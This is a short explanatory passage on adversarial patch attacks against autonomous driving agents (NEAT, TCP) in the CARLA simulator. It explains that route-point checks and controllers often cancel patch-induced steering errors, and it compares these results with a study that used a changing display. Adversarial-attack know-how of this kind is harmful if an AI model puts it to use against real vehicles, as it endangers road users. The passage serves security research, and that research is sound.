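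Other parts of the driving software can override a model's wrong output. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* tested fixed patches against three complete driving programs in CARLA without changing their code. Patches meant to stop the car often worked on more than one program, but those meant to steer it off course sometimes changed the model's output without changing the car's path. Two of the programs, NEAT and TCP, compare the planned path with the next GPS point on the route and steer towards that point if the two differ too much. The controller that turns a planned path into steering commands could also cancel the error.

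TCP was also one of the two models that Sun and colleagues steered off course. Their screen could continuously correct the victim's course, while a fixed patch cannot respond when the car turns back. The changing display is a likely explanation for the different results, but the two studies may also have used different versions of TCP.
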